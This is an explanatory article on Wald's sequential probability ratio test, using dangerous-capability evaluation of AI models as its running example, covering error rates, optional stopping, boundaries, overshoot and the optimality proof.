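# Wald's sequential probability ratio test as a way to accumulate evidence that an AI system is dangerous

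## Background: two hypotheses, two errors and the cost of looking early

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical method for deciding between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised it in 1943 for the American armed forces, which wanted to test munitions without firing more rounds than necessary. After each observation, the tester computes how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, then either chooses a hypothesis and stops or takes another observation. Statisticians have since applied the method to clinical trials and computerised examinations.

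Evaluators of AI systems face the same kind of decision. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a language model helps with a cyberattack when asked. The evaluator sends test requests one at a time, and a grader marks each reply as dangerous or not dangerous. Each run takes computing time and, if the grader is a human expert, costs a good deal of money. After forty runs, the grader has marked three replies as dangerous. The evaluator could raise the alarm now or continue to a hundred or two hundred runs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) considers early stopping in ordinary benchmarking, where an evaluator may want to check the uncertainty after every question and stop once the estimate of the model's accuracy is good enough.

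### Two hypotheses and two errors

A trial is one scored run of an AI system on a test item, with the outcome dangerous or not dangerous. The harm rate, p, is the probability that a trial gives a dangerous outcome under a stated way of testing and scoring. Changing the requests, the number of attempts per request or the grader's instructions changes p even if the model stays the same. The evaluator cannot observe p directly. Three dangerous outcomes in forty trials is a rate of 7.5%, but a model with a harm rate of 3% or 12% would also produce that result fairly often.

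To turn this into a decision, the tester sets two harm rates, an acceptable rate p0 and a higher, dangerous rate p1. The null hypothesis, H0, is that the harm rate is p0, and the alternative, H1, is that it is p1. In the cyberattack case, let p0 be 1% and p1 be 5%. The tester chooses both numbers rather than measuring them on AI systems already known to be dangerous. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left the choice of values to the investigator.

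The tester can make two errors. A false alarm is a verdict of danger on a system whose harm rate is acceptable, and its probability is alpha. A missed danger is a verdict of acceptability on a system whose harm rate is dangerous, and its probability is beta. (Statistics textbooks call these type I and type II errors.) QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes a passage in which Wald explains both probabilities as long-run frequencies. If a tester ran the procedure many times on systems with an acceptable harm rate, the share of wrong verdicts would settle near alpha. Alpha is therefore a property of the procedure. The probability that a particular alarm is false also depends on how plausible the danger was before testing.

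### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under H1 divided by their probability under H0. When trials are independent and share one harm rate, it is a simple product. Each dangerous outcome multiplies it by p1/p0, which is 5 in the cyberattack case, and each harmless outcome multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. For d dangerous outcomes in n trials:

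likelihood ratio = (p1/p0)^d × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − d)

Three dangerous replies in forty give a likelihood ratio of about 27, meaning the result is about 27 times as probable if the harm rate is 5% as if it is 1%. Two in forty would give a ratio of about 5, and one in forty would give almost exactly 1, which favours neither hypothesis.

The ratio converts what someone believed before the test into what they should believe after it, by a single multiplication:

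odds of H1 after the data = odds of H1 before the data × likelihood ratio

With a likelihood ratio of 27, an evaluator who began with odds of danger of 1 to 9 ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A colleague who began at even odds ends at 27 to 1. *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (2024) gives the probability of H0 after starting at even odds as 1/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio, so here it is 1 in 28. The two evaluators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which is a good reason to report the ratio separately.

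How much a given number of trials can change someone's mind depends heavily on the two rates being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a case with much rarer harm, where the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the dangerous rate is 0.1%, and there are 520 trials. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 if no trial produces a harmful output and 1.54 if exactly one does. Someone who started at even odds would move only to a 44% probability of danger in the first case and 61% in the second. With enough trials, a single harmful output can even be evidence for the acceptable rate, because more would be expected under H1. For example, with rates of 1% and 5%, one harmful output in 200 trials gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.001.

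### Tests with a fixed number of trials

Before Wald, the standard way to control both errors was to fix the number of trials in advance. The tester chooses n, runs all n trials, computes the likelihood ratio once, and declares danger if the ratio reaches a cutoff k, which determines alpha.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied the justification in 1933. They proved that, among all rules for n observations with a given false-alarm probability, the rule with a likelihood-ratio cutoff has the smallest probability of missing the danger. To see why, suppose a tester is choosing which possible results will lead to a declaration of danger. Each result added to the list raises the false-alarm probability by the result's probability under H0, and raises the probability of catching a real danger by its probability under H1. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first. Since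 the false-alarm probability may not exceed alpha, the best list starts with the results that have the highest likelihood ratios and continues downwards until that limit is reached.

With yes-or-no outcomes, the likelihood ratio rises with the number of dangerous outcomes, so a cutoff on the ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the count. In 200 trials with the rates of 1% and 5%, declaring danger at five or more dangerous replies gives a 5.2% probability of a false alarm and a 2.6% probability of a missed danger. Raising the cutoff to six lowers the false-alarm probability to 1.6% but raises the probability of a missed danger to 6.2%. Wald noted that with a fixed number of observations, an evaluator cannot make both error probabilities as small as they like, so doing that requires more trials.

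A model with the acceptable harm rate of 1% gives five or more dangerous replies in 200 only about one time in twenty, so five dangerous replies is on the border of statistical significance by the usual 5% convention. But the likelihood ratio for that result is 1.0, because a model with a 5% harm rate would give exactly five about as rarely as a model with a 1% harm rate. The result therefore favours neither hypothesis. Significance at the 5% level is a property of the rule the tester follows, and it can differ from the strength of the evidence in a particular result.

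A fixed sample size can waste trials. If eight of the first twenty replies are dangerous, the likelihood ratio already exceeds 200,000, but the plan still requires 180 more trials.

### What repeated looks do to the false-alarm rate

A fixed-size test limits the probability of a false alarm only if we look at the data once. Looking along the way and stopping as soon as the result is significant raises that probability above the limit, because each further look is another chance for a false alarm.

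In the cyberattack case, checking after every trial raises the probability of a false alarm well above 5%. Suppose the model's harm rate is the acceptable 1%, and the evaluator checks after each trial, up to 200, and declares danger the first time the count is significant at the 5% level. One dangerous reply within the first five trials is enough to declare danger, and this happens 4.9% of the time, nearly the full 5% allowed. The evaluator will also stop for two dangerous replies within 35 trials, three within 82, four within 137 or five within 198. Together, these five stopping rules give a false-alarm probability of about 14%. An evaluator who ran all 200 trials and tested once at the end, at the same 5% level, would need six dangerous replies to declare danger and would raise a false alarm 1.6% of the time.

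Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago, because doctors want to stop a trial once a drug is plainly working or plainly doing harm. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained it to clinicians in a two-page note. Ten looks at accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Ten tests on separate sets of data would raise it to 40%, but here each look reuses the data from earlier looks. McPherson's correction was to use a stricter threshold of 1.07% at every look, which restores the overall rate to 5%. It works only if the investigators settle the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

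An evaluator who checks after every trial and has set no end point cannot use such a correction, and the chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Peter Armitage, McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated this growth in 1969 for yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of one half, and Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their table by simulating 10,000 experiments for each entry. With a 5% test after every observation, about 17% of the experiments had raised a false alarm by the 50th observation, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th. If testing continues indefinitely, the evaluator will eventually get a significant result whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

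The habit persists in fields with far better computers. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) concerns surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, such as two job candidates. It simulated surveys in which the profiles' attributes had no effect on choices, and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values severely inflated the false positive rate. An anytime-valid procedure keeps its error guarantee however often the data are checked and whenever testing stops. On the same data, its false positive rate stayed below 5%.

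The opposite error, passing a dangerous model, matters as much in AI evaluation because a developer usually hopes for a pass. A harm rate of 5% can be rejected at the 5% level after 59 trials with no harmful outcomes, or after 93 trials with one. A developer who plans on 59 trials and extends the run to 93 after one harmful outcome gets two chances to pass, and a model with a 5% harm rate now passes 7.5% of the time. Each further extension raises that figure. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer decides to run a few more trials "to be sure" only when the first result is unwelcome.

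### How the sequential test arose

A naval officer's impatience prompted the question that led Wald to his test. During the Second World War, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked on military problems such as the settings of artillery fuses and the armament of fighter aircraft. Its director of research, W. Allen Wallis, described the episode in a 1950 letter and a 1980 article, and his colleague, the economist Milton Friedman, retold it in his memoirs.

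The Navy wanted to compare two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs. According to Friedman, in a passage that QuantEcon reprints, the textbook plan called for about 1,000 firings. The Navy would judge design A superior if it did better in more than 53% of them, and design B superior if A did better in fewer than 47%. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected to Wallis that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds, or a few thousand in a larger trial, that there was no point in going on. Schuyler was in effect asking for a rule to determine when to stop early.

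Wallis saw that the best possible test at exactly N observations need not be the best overall. He reasoned that a rule somewhat less efficient at N might be better if it had a good chance of finishing much earlier. He and Friedman worked on this in 1943 and made some progress. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what happened next. On a walk down Morningside Drive, Friedman said the idea was probably bigger than any either of them would hit on again in a lifetime. Friedman was fairly confident they could finish it themselves, but Wallis doubted his own mathematical ability. They decided to give the idea to a stronger mathematician, knowing they might never get credit for it.

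Wald was a mathematician born in Austria-Hungary who had left Vienna for the United States after the Nazis took over Austria in 1938. Wallis and Friedman needed permission even to approach him, because his time was supposedly "too valuable to be wasted". He was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected sequential tests, if they existed, to be less powerful than the ones already in use. A day later he telephoned again to say that such tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them. *Testing randomness* (2019) dates the design to April 1943.

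*Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) credits the suggestion to Friedman and to Samuel S. Wilks of a sister group at Princeton, and leaves Wallis out. Wallis's account is better evidence because he was in the room and wrote it down within seven years. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* traces the idea to the sampling schemes that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig began to develop in 1929, in which an inspector draws a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first is inconclusive. Walter Bartky extended this to many stages in 1943. In Britain, George Barnard was working on similar methods, and at Bletchley Park Alan Turing had independently built a sequential method for deciding whether two enciphered German messages belonged together.

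The American authorities kept Wald's work classified for most of the war. Wald published the theory in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and a book followed in 1947. His test sets two boundaries for the likelihood ratio rather than a fixed number of trials. The tester stops and declares danger at the upper boundary, or stops and declares the system acceptable at the lower one.

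## How the test works: two boundaries and a region between them

Before the first trial of Wald's test, the tester sets the acceptable rate p0, the dangerous rate p1, and the two error probabilities alpha and beta. The tester uses alpha and beta to calculate an upper boundary A and a lower boundary B for the likelihood ratio. The values between B and A make up the continuation region. While the ratio stays there, the tester keeps running trials.

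Testers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios. The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each independent trial adds a fixed amount to it. Calling a trial with no dangerous outcome "clean", the procedure is:

1. Set the running total to 0. Before any data the likelihood ratio is 1, and ln 1 = 0.
2. Run one trial and score it.
3. If the outcome is dangerous, add ln(p1/p0), which is a positive number. If it is clean, add ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative.
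4. If the total is at or above ln A, stop and declare danger.
5. If the total is at or below ln B, stop and declare the system acceptable.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### The cyberattack example, trial by trial

In the cyberattack example p0 is 1% and p1 is 5%. Suppose the evaluator will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm (alpha) but only a 1% chance of a missed danger (beta), because passing a dangerous model is the worse mistake. Wald's formulas then give the boundaries A = (1 − beta)/alpha = 0.99/0.05 = 19.8 and B = beta/(1 − alpha) = 0.01/0.95 = 1/95. On the logarithmic scale the boundaries are 2.99 and −4.55.

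A dangerous reply adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the total, and a clean reply subtracts 0.041, so one dangerous reply outweighs 39 clean ones. A clean reply carries little information because it is very likely under both hypotheses.

If every reply is clean, the total falls slowly and reaches the lower boundary at trial 111. If the first two replies are dangerous, the total reaches 3.22 and the test stops. The table shows four invented sequences.

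| Trials with a dangerous reply | Total just after each one | Test stops at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | trial 111, total −4.58 | acceptable |
| 3, 6 | 1.53, 3.05 | trial 6, total 3.05 | dangerous |
| 20, 60 | 0.83, 0.83 | trial 191, total −4.58 | acceptable |
| 30, 50, 80, 85 | 0.41, 1.24, 1.65, 3.10 | trial 85, total 3.10 | dangerous |

In the third sequence, the 39 clean replies between trials 20 and 60 almost exactly cancel the second dangerous reply, so the total returns to 0.83. Two dangerous replies in quick succession stop the test only if they come early. After 100 clean replies the total is −4.12, and two dangerous replies in a row would raise it only to −0.91.

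Because the total depends only on how many trials there have been and how many were dangerous, the evaluator can translate the whole test into counts before starting. The test ends in an alarm if the second dangerous reply comes by trial 7, the third by trial 47, or the fourth by trial 87, with 40 more trials allowed for each further reply. It ends with the system judged acceptable at trial 111 if there have been no dangerous replies, at trial 151 if there has been one, and at trial 191 if there have been two. The evaluator who saw three dangerous replies in forty trials and wondered whether to go on would have stopped with an alarm at the third.

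The test takes a long time to reach a clean verdict mostly because the limit on missed dangers is strict. If the evaluator allowed a 5% chance of missing a danger instead of 1%, the test would end after 72 clean trials in a row.

### Where the boundaries come from

Wald's formulas follow from a short argument about the sequences of outcomes that end the test. Let alpha′ and beta′ be the test's actual error probabilities, as opposed to the targets alpha and beta. Any sequence that ends at the upper boundary has a likelihood ratio of at least A, so it is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0.

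Now add up the probabilities of all such sequences. Under H0 they sum to alpha′, the probability of a false alarm. Under H1 they sum to the probability of catching a real danger, which is 1 − beta′, provided the test always ends in one verdict or the other. So:

1 − beta′ ≥ A × alpha′

The same argument at the lower boundary, where the ratio is at most B, gives:

beta′ ≤ B × (1 − alpha′)

These are Wald's inequalities. Both would be equalities if the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary when the test stopped, and solving them would then give A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha). Wald proposed using these values as approximations, even though the ratio usually lands a little past the boundary.

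The formulas for the boundaries contain neither p0 nor p1. To find the cutoff for a fixed-size test, the tester has to work out the distribution of the number of dangerous outcomes under H0, but here the error probabilities alone are enough to set the boundaries. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of online lecture notes, calls this the "SPRT miracle".

### What the approximate boundaries guarantee

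With Wald's boundaries the two actual errors add up to no more than alpha + beta. To see this, put A = (1 − beta)/alpha into the first inequality and B = beta/(1 − alpha) into the second, and clear the fractions:

alpha′ × (1 − beta) ≤ alpha × (1 − beta′)

beta′ × (1 − alpha) ≤ beta × (1 − alpha′)

When the two inequalities are added and multiplied out, the products alpha′ × beta and alpha × beta′ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving alpha′ + beta′ ≤ alpha + beta. In the cyberattack example, the two error rates therefore add up to at most 6%, and at least one of them must be at or below its target.

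One of the two error rates can exceed its target, but only slightly. The first inequality implies that alpha′ is at most alpha/(1 − beta), which is 5.05% here, and the second implies that beta′ is at most beta/(1 − alpha), which is 1.05%. Lehmann (2012), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, called the excess negligible when the targets lie between 1% and 10%. The claim in the online lecture notes that Wald's boundaries keep each error rate at or below its target is not quite true.

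The test's actual error rates can differ from their targets because the likelihood ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot a boundary. Suppose the two harm rates are 1/3 and 2/3, so that a dangerous outcome doubles the ratio and a clean one halves it. Targets of 5.6% for false alarms and 10.5% for missed dangers put the boundaries at about 16 and 1/9. The ratio moves through powers of two, so it can land on 16 but skips 1/9 and stops at 1/16. With an effective lower boundary of 1/16, both error rates are 1/17, or about 5.9%, which is slightly above the target for false alarms and well below the target for missed dangers.

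A tester who needs a strict guarantee on each error can set A = 1/alpha and B = beta. Wald's inequalities then give alpha′ ≤ alpha and beta′ ≤ beta, because 1 − beta′ and 1 − alpha′ are at most 1. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, call this Wald's conservative test. It barely changes the cyberattack example. The boundaries become 20 and 1/100, alarms occur at the same trial numbers, and a clean sequence has to last 112 trials instead of 111. With targets this small, there is little reason to use the approximate version.

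The limit on false alarms at a harm rate of 1% also covers every lower rate, and the limit on missed dangers at 5% covers every higher one. This follows from Lehmann's proof that the probability of an alarm never falls as the harm rate rises. To see why for yes-or-no outcomes, suppose each trial draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as dangerous if the number is below the harm rate. With the same random numbers, raising the harm rate can turn clean outcomes into dangerous ones but never the reverse, so the running total is at least as high at every trial. Rates between 1% and 5% have no guarantee, so choosing p0 and p1 means accepting either verdict there.

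### Why the test ends

The first of Wald's inequalities relies on the test always reaching a verdict. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, contains a short proof that it does so with probability 1. The proof uses the fact that some streak of outcomes is long enough to carry the total across the entire continuation region, and that such a streak eventually occurs.

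In the cyberattack example, the continuation region is 7.54 wide on the logarithmic scale. A streak of 183 clean replies lowers the total by slightly more than that, so it ends the test whatever the total was at the start of the streak. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 16% chance of giving 183 clean replies in a row. The chance that the test outlasts a batch of 183 trials is therefore at most 84%, and the chance that it outlasts ten such batches is at most 18%. This limit shrinks towards zero as the number of batches grows. The same argument works for any harm rate below 100%, because a model with such a rate always has some chance of producing a long enough clean streak. A model that always gives dangerous replies ends the test at trial 2.

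These limits are very loose because they count only one way of finishing. The expected number of trials is far smaller. *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) states the general result, known as Stein's lemma. For independent trials with the same distribution, the probability that the test is still running after n trials falls at least as fast as a geometric sequence. A very long test is therefore possible but unlikely. The test is slowest for models with a harm rate near 2.5%, where the effects of dangerous and clean replies on the total cancel out on average.

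### Overshoot

The ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, and statisticians call the excess overshoot. Suppose the dangerous replies in the cyberattack example come at trials 1, 8 and 9. After trial 8 the likelihood ratio is 19.5, just short of the boundary at 19.8. The reply at trial 9 multiplies it by 5, and the test stops at 97.6. That sequence is 97.6 times as probable under H1 as under H0, but the derivation of Wald's inequality uses only the fact that it is at least 19.8 times as probable. The false-alarm probability is therefore lower than the upper bound the inequality gives.

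The overshoot can be no larger than the change from a single observation, as the MIT notes point out. In this example a dangerous reply multiplies the ratio by 5, so the ratio at an alarm is always below 99. A clean reply lowers the ratio by only about 4%, so any overshoot at the lower boundary is tiny. When harms are rare, nearly all the overshoot happens at the upper boundary.

We can compute the test's actual error probabilities by tracking the probability of each possible count of dangerous replies from trial to trial. The probability of a false alarm is about 2.9%, a little more than half the 5% the evaluator allowed, and the probability of missing a danger is about 1.0%.

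Lehmann reports the same pattern for a test of 5% against 17%, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. The actual error rates are 3.1% and 9.9%. Boundaries that a statistician found by trial and error bring them to 4.6% and 9.7% and need fewer trials on average. Lehmann expected the waste to be moderate in most cases, because the total is still inside the region one observation before the end, so the excess comes only from the last observation.

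An identity by de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, accounts for the lost allowance exactly. Under H0, each trial leaves the average value of the likelihood ratio unchanged. In the cyberattack example, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99), which is exactly 1. Since the ratio starts at 1, its average over all possible sequences stays at 1, and that total splits into three parts:

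1 = A × (probability of an alarm) + (average overshoot) + (average ratio in sequences with no alarm)

The average overshoot here counts sequences with no alarm as zero. For the finished cyberattack test, the three parts are about 0.57, 0.42 (overshoot) and 0.01 of the total. Without overshoot, the false-alarm probability would be very close to 5%.

De la Peña and colleagues work through a case with only an upper boundary, at 20, testing a rate of 50% against 90% for up to 50 trials. The three parts are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0004. The false-alarm probability is therefore 0.70/20, or 3.5%, which is below the 5% maximum for a boundary of 20. The third part limits how much more testing could add. However long the test continued past trial 50, the false-alarm probability could rise by no more than 0.0004/20.

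One remedy is to lower the boundary until the false-alarm probability is close to its target. In this case de la Peña and colleagues lower it to 16.66, which gives 4.9% over 50 trials. This barely improves detection of a real difference because the test almost always detected it anyway. The improvement is larger when the hypotheses are closer together. For 50% against 60% over 150 trials, lowering the boundary from 20 to 13.15 raises the probability of detecting a true 60% rate from 64% to 71%. But with a lowered boundary, the 5% guarantee holds only up to the planned number of trials, so a developer who extended this test beyond 150 trials would lose it.

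### Removing the overshoot

Fischer and Ramdas remove overshoot without fixing a maximum number of trials. Their method is simplest for a test with only an upper boundary, at 1/alpha. Such a test stops only when there is enough evidence of danger, so it can't be used to declare the system acceptable.

The tester first caps the ratio at 1/alpha, so an outcome that would take it higher takes it to exactly 1/alpha. This doesn't change the verdict, because the test would stop at that point anyway, but it lowers the average multiplier under H0 below 1. The false-alarm guarantee only requires that average to be at most 1, so the tester can scale up the next multiplier by a boosting factor, the largest that keeps the average at or below 1. The boosted ratio is never lower than the original one before the test stops, so the boosted test never stops later.

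In the cyberattack example with an upper boundary of 20, suppose the first reply is dangerous, which puts the ratio at 5. A second dangerous reply would take it to 25, which the cap reduces to 20. The boosting factor for the next trial is therefore 1.0105, and a clean reply multiplies the ratio by 0.970 instead of 0.960. The ratio falls more slowly, so a second dangerous reply raises the alarm if it comes by trial 8, compared with trial 7 in the ordinary test.

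One extra trial is a small gain, and the published simulations suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of data. Most of them use normally distributed measurements with a known spread and hypotheses that differ in the mean. For the test with only an upper boundary, Fischer and Ramdas ran 10,000 simulated tests for each size of difference, with alpha at 5%. Boosting reduced the number of observations by 3.4% to 11.8%, with larger reductions for larger differences, and raised the false-alarm rate to almost exactly 5%. At an alpha of 1%, the reductions were 2.3% to 8.4%.

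For the test with two boundaries, Fischer and Ramdas boost both the usual ratio of H1 to H0 and its inverse, which tests H1 as the null hypothesis. The test declares the system acceptable when the boosted inverse ratio crosses its own boundary. They proved that this keeps both errors at or below their targets and never stops later than Wald's conservative test. They could not prove that it stops as early as the test with Wald's approximate boundaries, since those lack the error guarantees, but in simulations the boosted test needed fewer observations than the approximate one for every value of beta they tried.

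Boosting works less well on yes-or-no outcomes, the usual data in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. When Fischer and Ramdas boosted a test for yes-or-no data drawn from a finite population, with rates of 50% and 55%, the saving was small but consistent. In the version with two boundaries, it can also be impossible to bring the average multiplier up to exactly 1. In their example, the rates are 1/3 and 2/3, the ratio is 8, the upper boundary is 20 and the lower one is 7. Any boosting factor up to 1.75 leaves the average at 5/6 or less, and any larger factor pushes it above 1. To use up the remaining allowance, they suggest drawing a random number, which in this case would turn a clean outcome into an alarm one time in ten. This is mathematically sound, but an evaluator would struggle to justify holding back a model because of a random draw.

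Older remedies do better in some settings. David Siegmund calculated the average overshoot and moved the boundaries inwards to compensate. When Fischer and Ramdas compared the two methods on normally distributed data, Siegmund's test needed fewer observations, substantially fewer in the version with two boundaries, and they recommend it wherever its approximations are reliable. Those approximations are exact only in the limit of very small error probabilities, and the correction must be recalculated for each kind of data. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) credits M. A. Girshick with finding, in 1946, exact boundaries for yes-or-no trials.

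In the cyberattack example, an evaluator can compute the exact error rates on a laptop, as above, and adjust the upper boundary if 2.9% is too cautious. Leaving the boundary alone is also defensible, since the only downside is a slightly slower alarm.

### The false-alarm bound without independence

The bound "false-alarm probability at most 1/A" does not require independent trials. Its derivation used only the fact that every sequence ending in an alarm is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. Coad defines the test with this generality. Each hypothesis gives a joint probability for every possible sequence of observations, whatever the dependence between them, and the likelihood ratio is the probability under H1 divided by the probability under H0. The bound also holds if the test might never end, because the probability of an alarm under H1 is still at most 1.

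The online lecture notes illustrate this with sampling without replacement, which can also occur in AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 200 attack prompts and uses each one at most once, in random order, and that each prompt either always gets a dangerous reply from the model or never does. H0 is that exactly 2 of the prompts work, and H1 is that exactly 10 do. The trials are dependent because each result changes the odds for the next.

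The evaluator can still build the likelihood ratio by multiplying, as long as each factor uses the probability of the new outcome given everything seen so far. If the first prompt works, the factor is 10/2, or 5, as before. If the second also works, the factor is 9/1, because nine working prompts would remain under H1 and only one under H0. The ratio is then 45, compared with 25 for independent trials. A third success would rule out H0. Clean replies also count for more as the bank empties. The first multiplies the ratio by 0.960, but after 100 clean replies, the next would multiply it by 90/98, or 0.918. With the same boundaries, an unbroken clean sequence now ends the test after 85 trials instead of 111, because each clean reply leaves fewer prompts that could be among the ten working ones.

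In both versions, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/19.8, no matter how many times the evaluator looks or why they stop early. This bound requires the probabilities under H0 to be correct. If the evaluator sends ten rewordings of one prompt and multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were ten independent trials, the product is not the true likelihood ratio, and the bound does not apply to it.

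The false-alarm bound holds even if H1 is inaccurate, because the numerator of the ratio can come from any probability model the evaluator chooses in advance. If the evaluator guesses that a dangerous model would have a harm rate of 5% and the true figure is 3%, the test may take longer or miss the danger, but the probability of a false alarm on an acceptable model will still be at most 1/A. The limit on missed dangers, however, holds only if the probabilities under H1 are right, so it depends on how well the evaluator has described the behaviour of a dangerous system.

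## Why the test needs the fewest trials on average

An evaluator could control the two errors with a fixed number of trials or with many other stopping rules. Wald's test is preferable because it needs the fewest trials on average for the same error rates. This was a conjecture for several years until Wald and Wolfowitz proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948).

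### The theorem

Take a sequential probability ratio test with boundaries B below 1 and A above 1, and let alpha′ and beta′ be its actual probabilities of a false alarm and a missed danger. Now take any other test of the same two hypotheses whose error probabilities are no larger than alpha′ and beta′. The theorem is a pair of inequalities:

expected trials under H0, Wald's test ≤ expected trials under H0, other test

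expected trials under H1, Wald's test ≤ expected trials under H1, other test

The trials must be independent and share one distribution, and both hypotheses must be simple, meaning that each fixes the harm rate at a single number. Wald and Wolfowitz also assumed that the rival test has a finite expected number of trials. Apart from that, the rival can be any test, including one that analyzes the data every fifty trials or one whose boundaries narrow over time.

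The theorem shows that a single test needs the fewest trials on average both when the system is dangerous and when it is acceptable. The MIT notes on *The sequential probability ratio test* call this result "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect a tester to be able to catch dangerous systems sooner by spending longer on acceptable ones.

The comparison uses the test's actual error probabilities, not its targets. In the cyberattack example, overshoot lowers the false-alarm probability from the 5% target to 2.9%. Wald's test therefore needs the fewest trials on average among tests with a false-alarm probability of at most 2.9% and a miss probability of at most 1.0%. A test with a false-alarm probability of 5% could need fewer.

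### Why the best rule is a pair of thresholds

The standard proof goes through a different problem, in which the evaluator has a prior probability of danger and a price for everything. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, F the cost of a false alarm and c the cost of one trial, and let π be the evaluator's current probability that the system is dangerous. Each trial changes π by Bayes' rule. At any moment the evaluator can do one of three things:

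- declare the system acceptable, at an expected cost of π × M
- declare danger, at an expected cost of (1 − π) × F
- pay c for another trial and then face the same choice with a new π

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) develops the general theory of such choices for any number of actions. It also gives explicit solutions for the case here, with two actions and a cost proportional to the number of trials. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, the paper's method of reasoning backwards from the last decision anticipated Richard Bellman's dynamic programming.

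The evaluator's best decision depends only on π. Money already spent on trials can't be recovered, and future trials work the same way as earlier ones, so an evaluator who reaches π = 30% after 200 trials is in the same position as one who starts at 30%. The rule therefore has to divide the values of π between 0 and 1 into those where the evaluator stops and those where testing continues.

To see how it divides, we can write the expected loss of any fixed plan for further testing as π times its average loss on a dangerous system plus (1 − π) times its average loss on an acceptable one, which is a straight line in π. The lowest expected loss the evaluator can achieve by testing further, h(π), is the minimum of these lines at each π. A minimum of straight lines is concave, so the graph of h never falls below a straight line joining two of its points.

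Declaring the system acceptable has an expected loss of π × M. At π = 0 this loss is zero, while another trial adds a loss of c, so stopping is better. The difference π × M − h(π) is convex because it is a straight line minus a concave curve. It equals −c at π = 0, and a convex function that starts below zero can cross zero at most once. The values of π at which the evaluator should declare the system acceptable therefore form one interval starting at 0. By the same argument starting from π = 1, the values at which the evaluator should declare danger form one interval ending at 1. The evaluator continues testing when π lies between these intervals.

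The two thresholds on π are also thresholds on the likelihood ratio, because the odds of danger are the prior odds multiplied by that ratio. If the evaluator starts at even odds, the boundaries in the cyberattack example, 19.8 and 1/95, mean stopping when the probability of danger reaches 95.2% or falls to 1.0%.

The gap is empty, and no amount of doubt justifies running a trial, if a single trial costs more than M × F/(M + F). This is the highest expected cost of deciding at once, reached when π = F/(M + F) and both declarations have the same expected cost. When M and F are equal, the limit is half the cost of an error.

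### From the thresholds to the theorem

The reasoning so far shows that anyone with a prior and a set of costs should use Wald's test, but the theorem involves neither. Wald and Wolfowitz closed this gap by showing the converse, that every sequential probability ratio test minimizes expected cost for some choice of costs.

The lecture notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) give a compact version. Start with the test to be defended, with its boundaries A and B. The notes prove that one can find a prior and costs that make this test optimal, and that the prior probability of danger can be as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes. (Shifting the prior would normally shift the boundaries, but adjusting M, F and c brings them back.) Let a rival test have errors no larger than the original. Since the original has the lowest total cost, and the rival loses nothing on errors, the rival can't make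 up the difference on trials:

(1 − π) × (extra trials of the rival under H0) + π × (extra trials of the rival under H1) ≥ 0

As π approaches 1, the first term vanishes, so the rival cannot need fewer trials on average under H1. As π approaches 0, the second term vanishes, and the same holds under H0. The prior and the costs are used only in the proof and do not appear in the result. The notes also show that the theorem holds against rivals that randomise and rivals whose expected number of trials is infinite under one hypothesis.

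Wald and Wolfowitz's original proof had a gap. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that proving the rule optimal requires first knowing that it always stops. This follows if the rule is a sequential probability ratio test, but Wald and Wolfowitz had used the rule's optimality to show that it is one. Skibinsky's paper removes this circularity, and the result has not been in doubt since. Lucien Le Cam and Erich Lehmann simplified the argument, and others have found different proofs.

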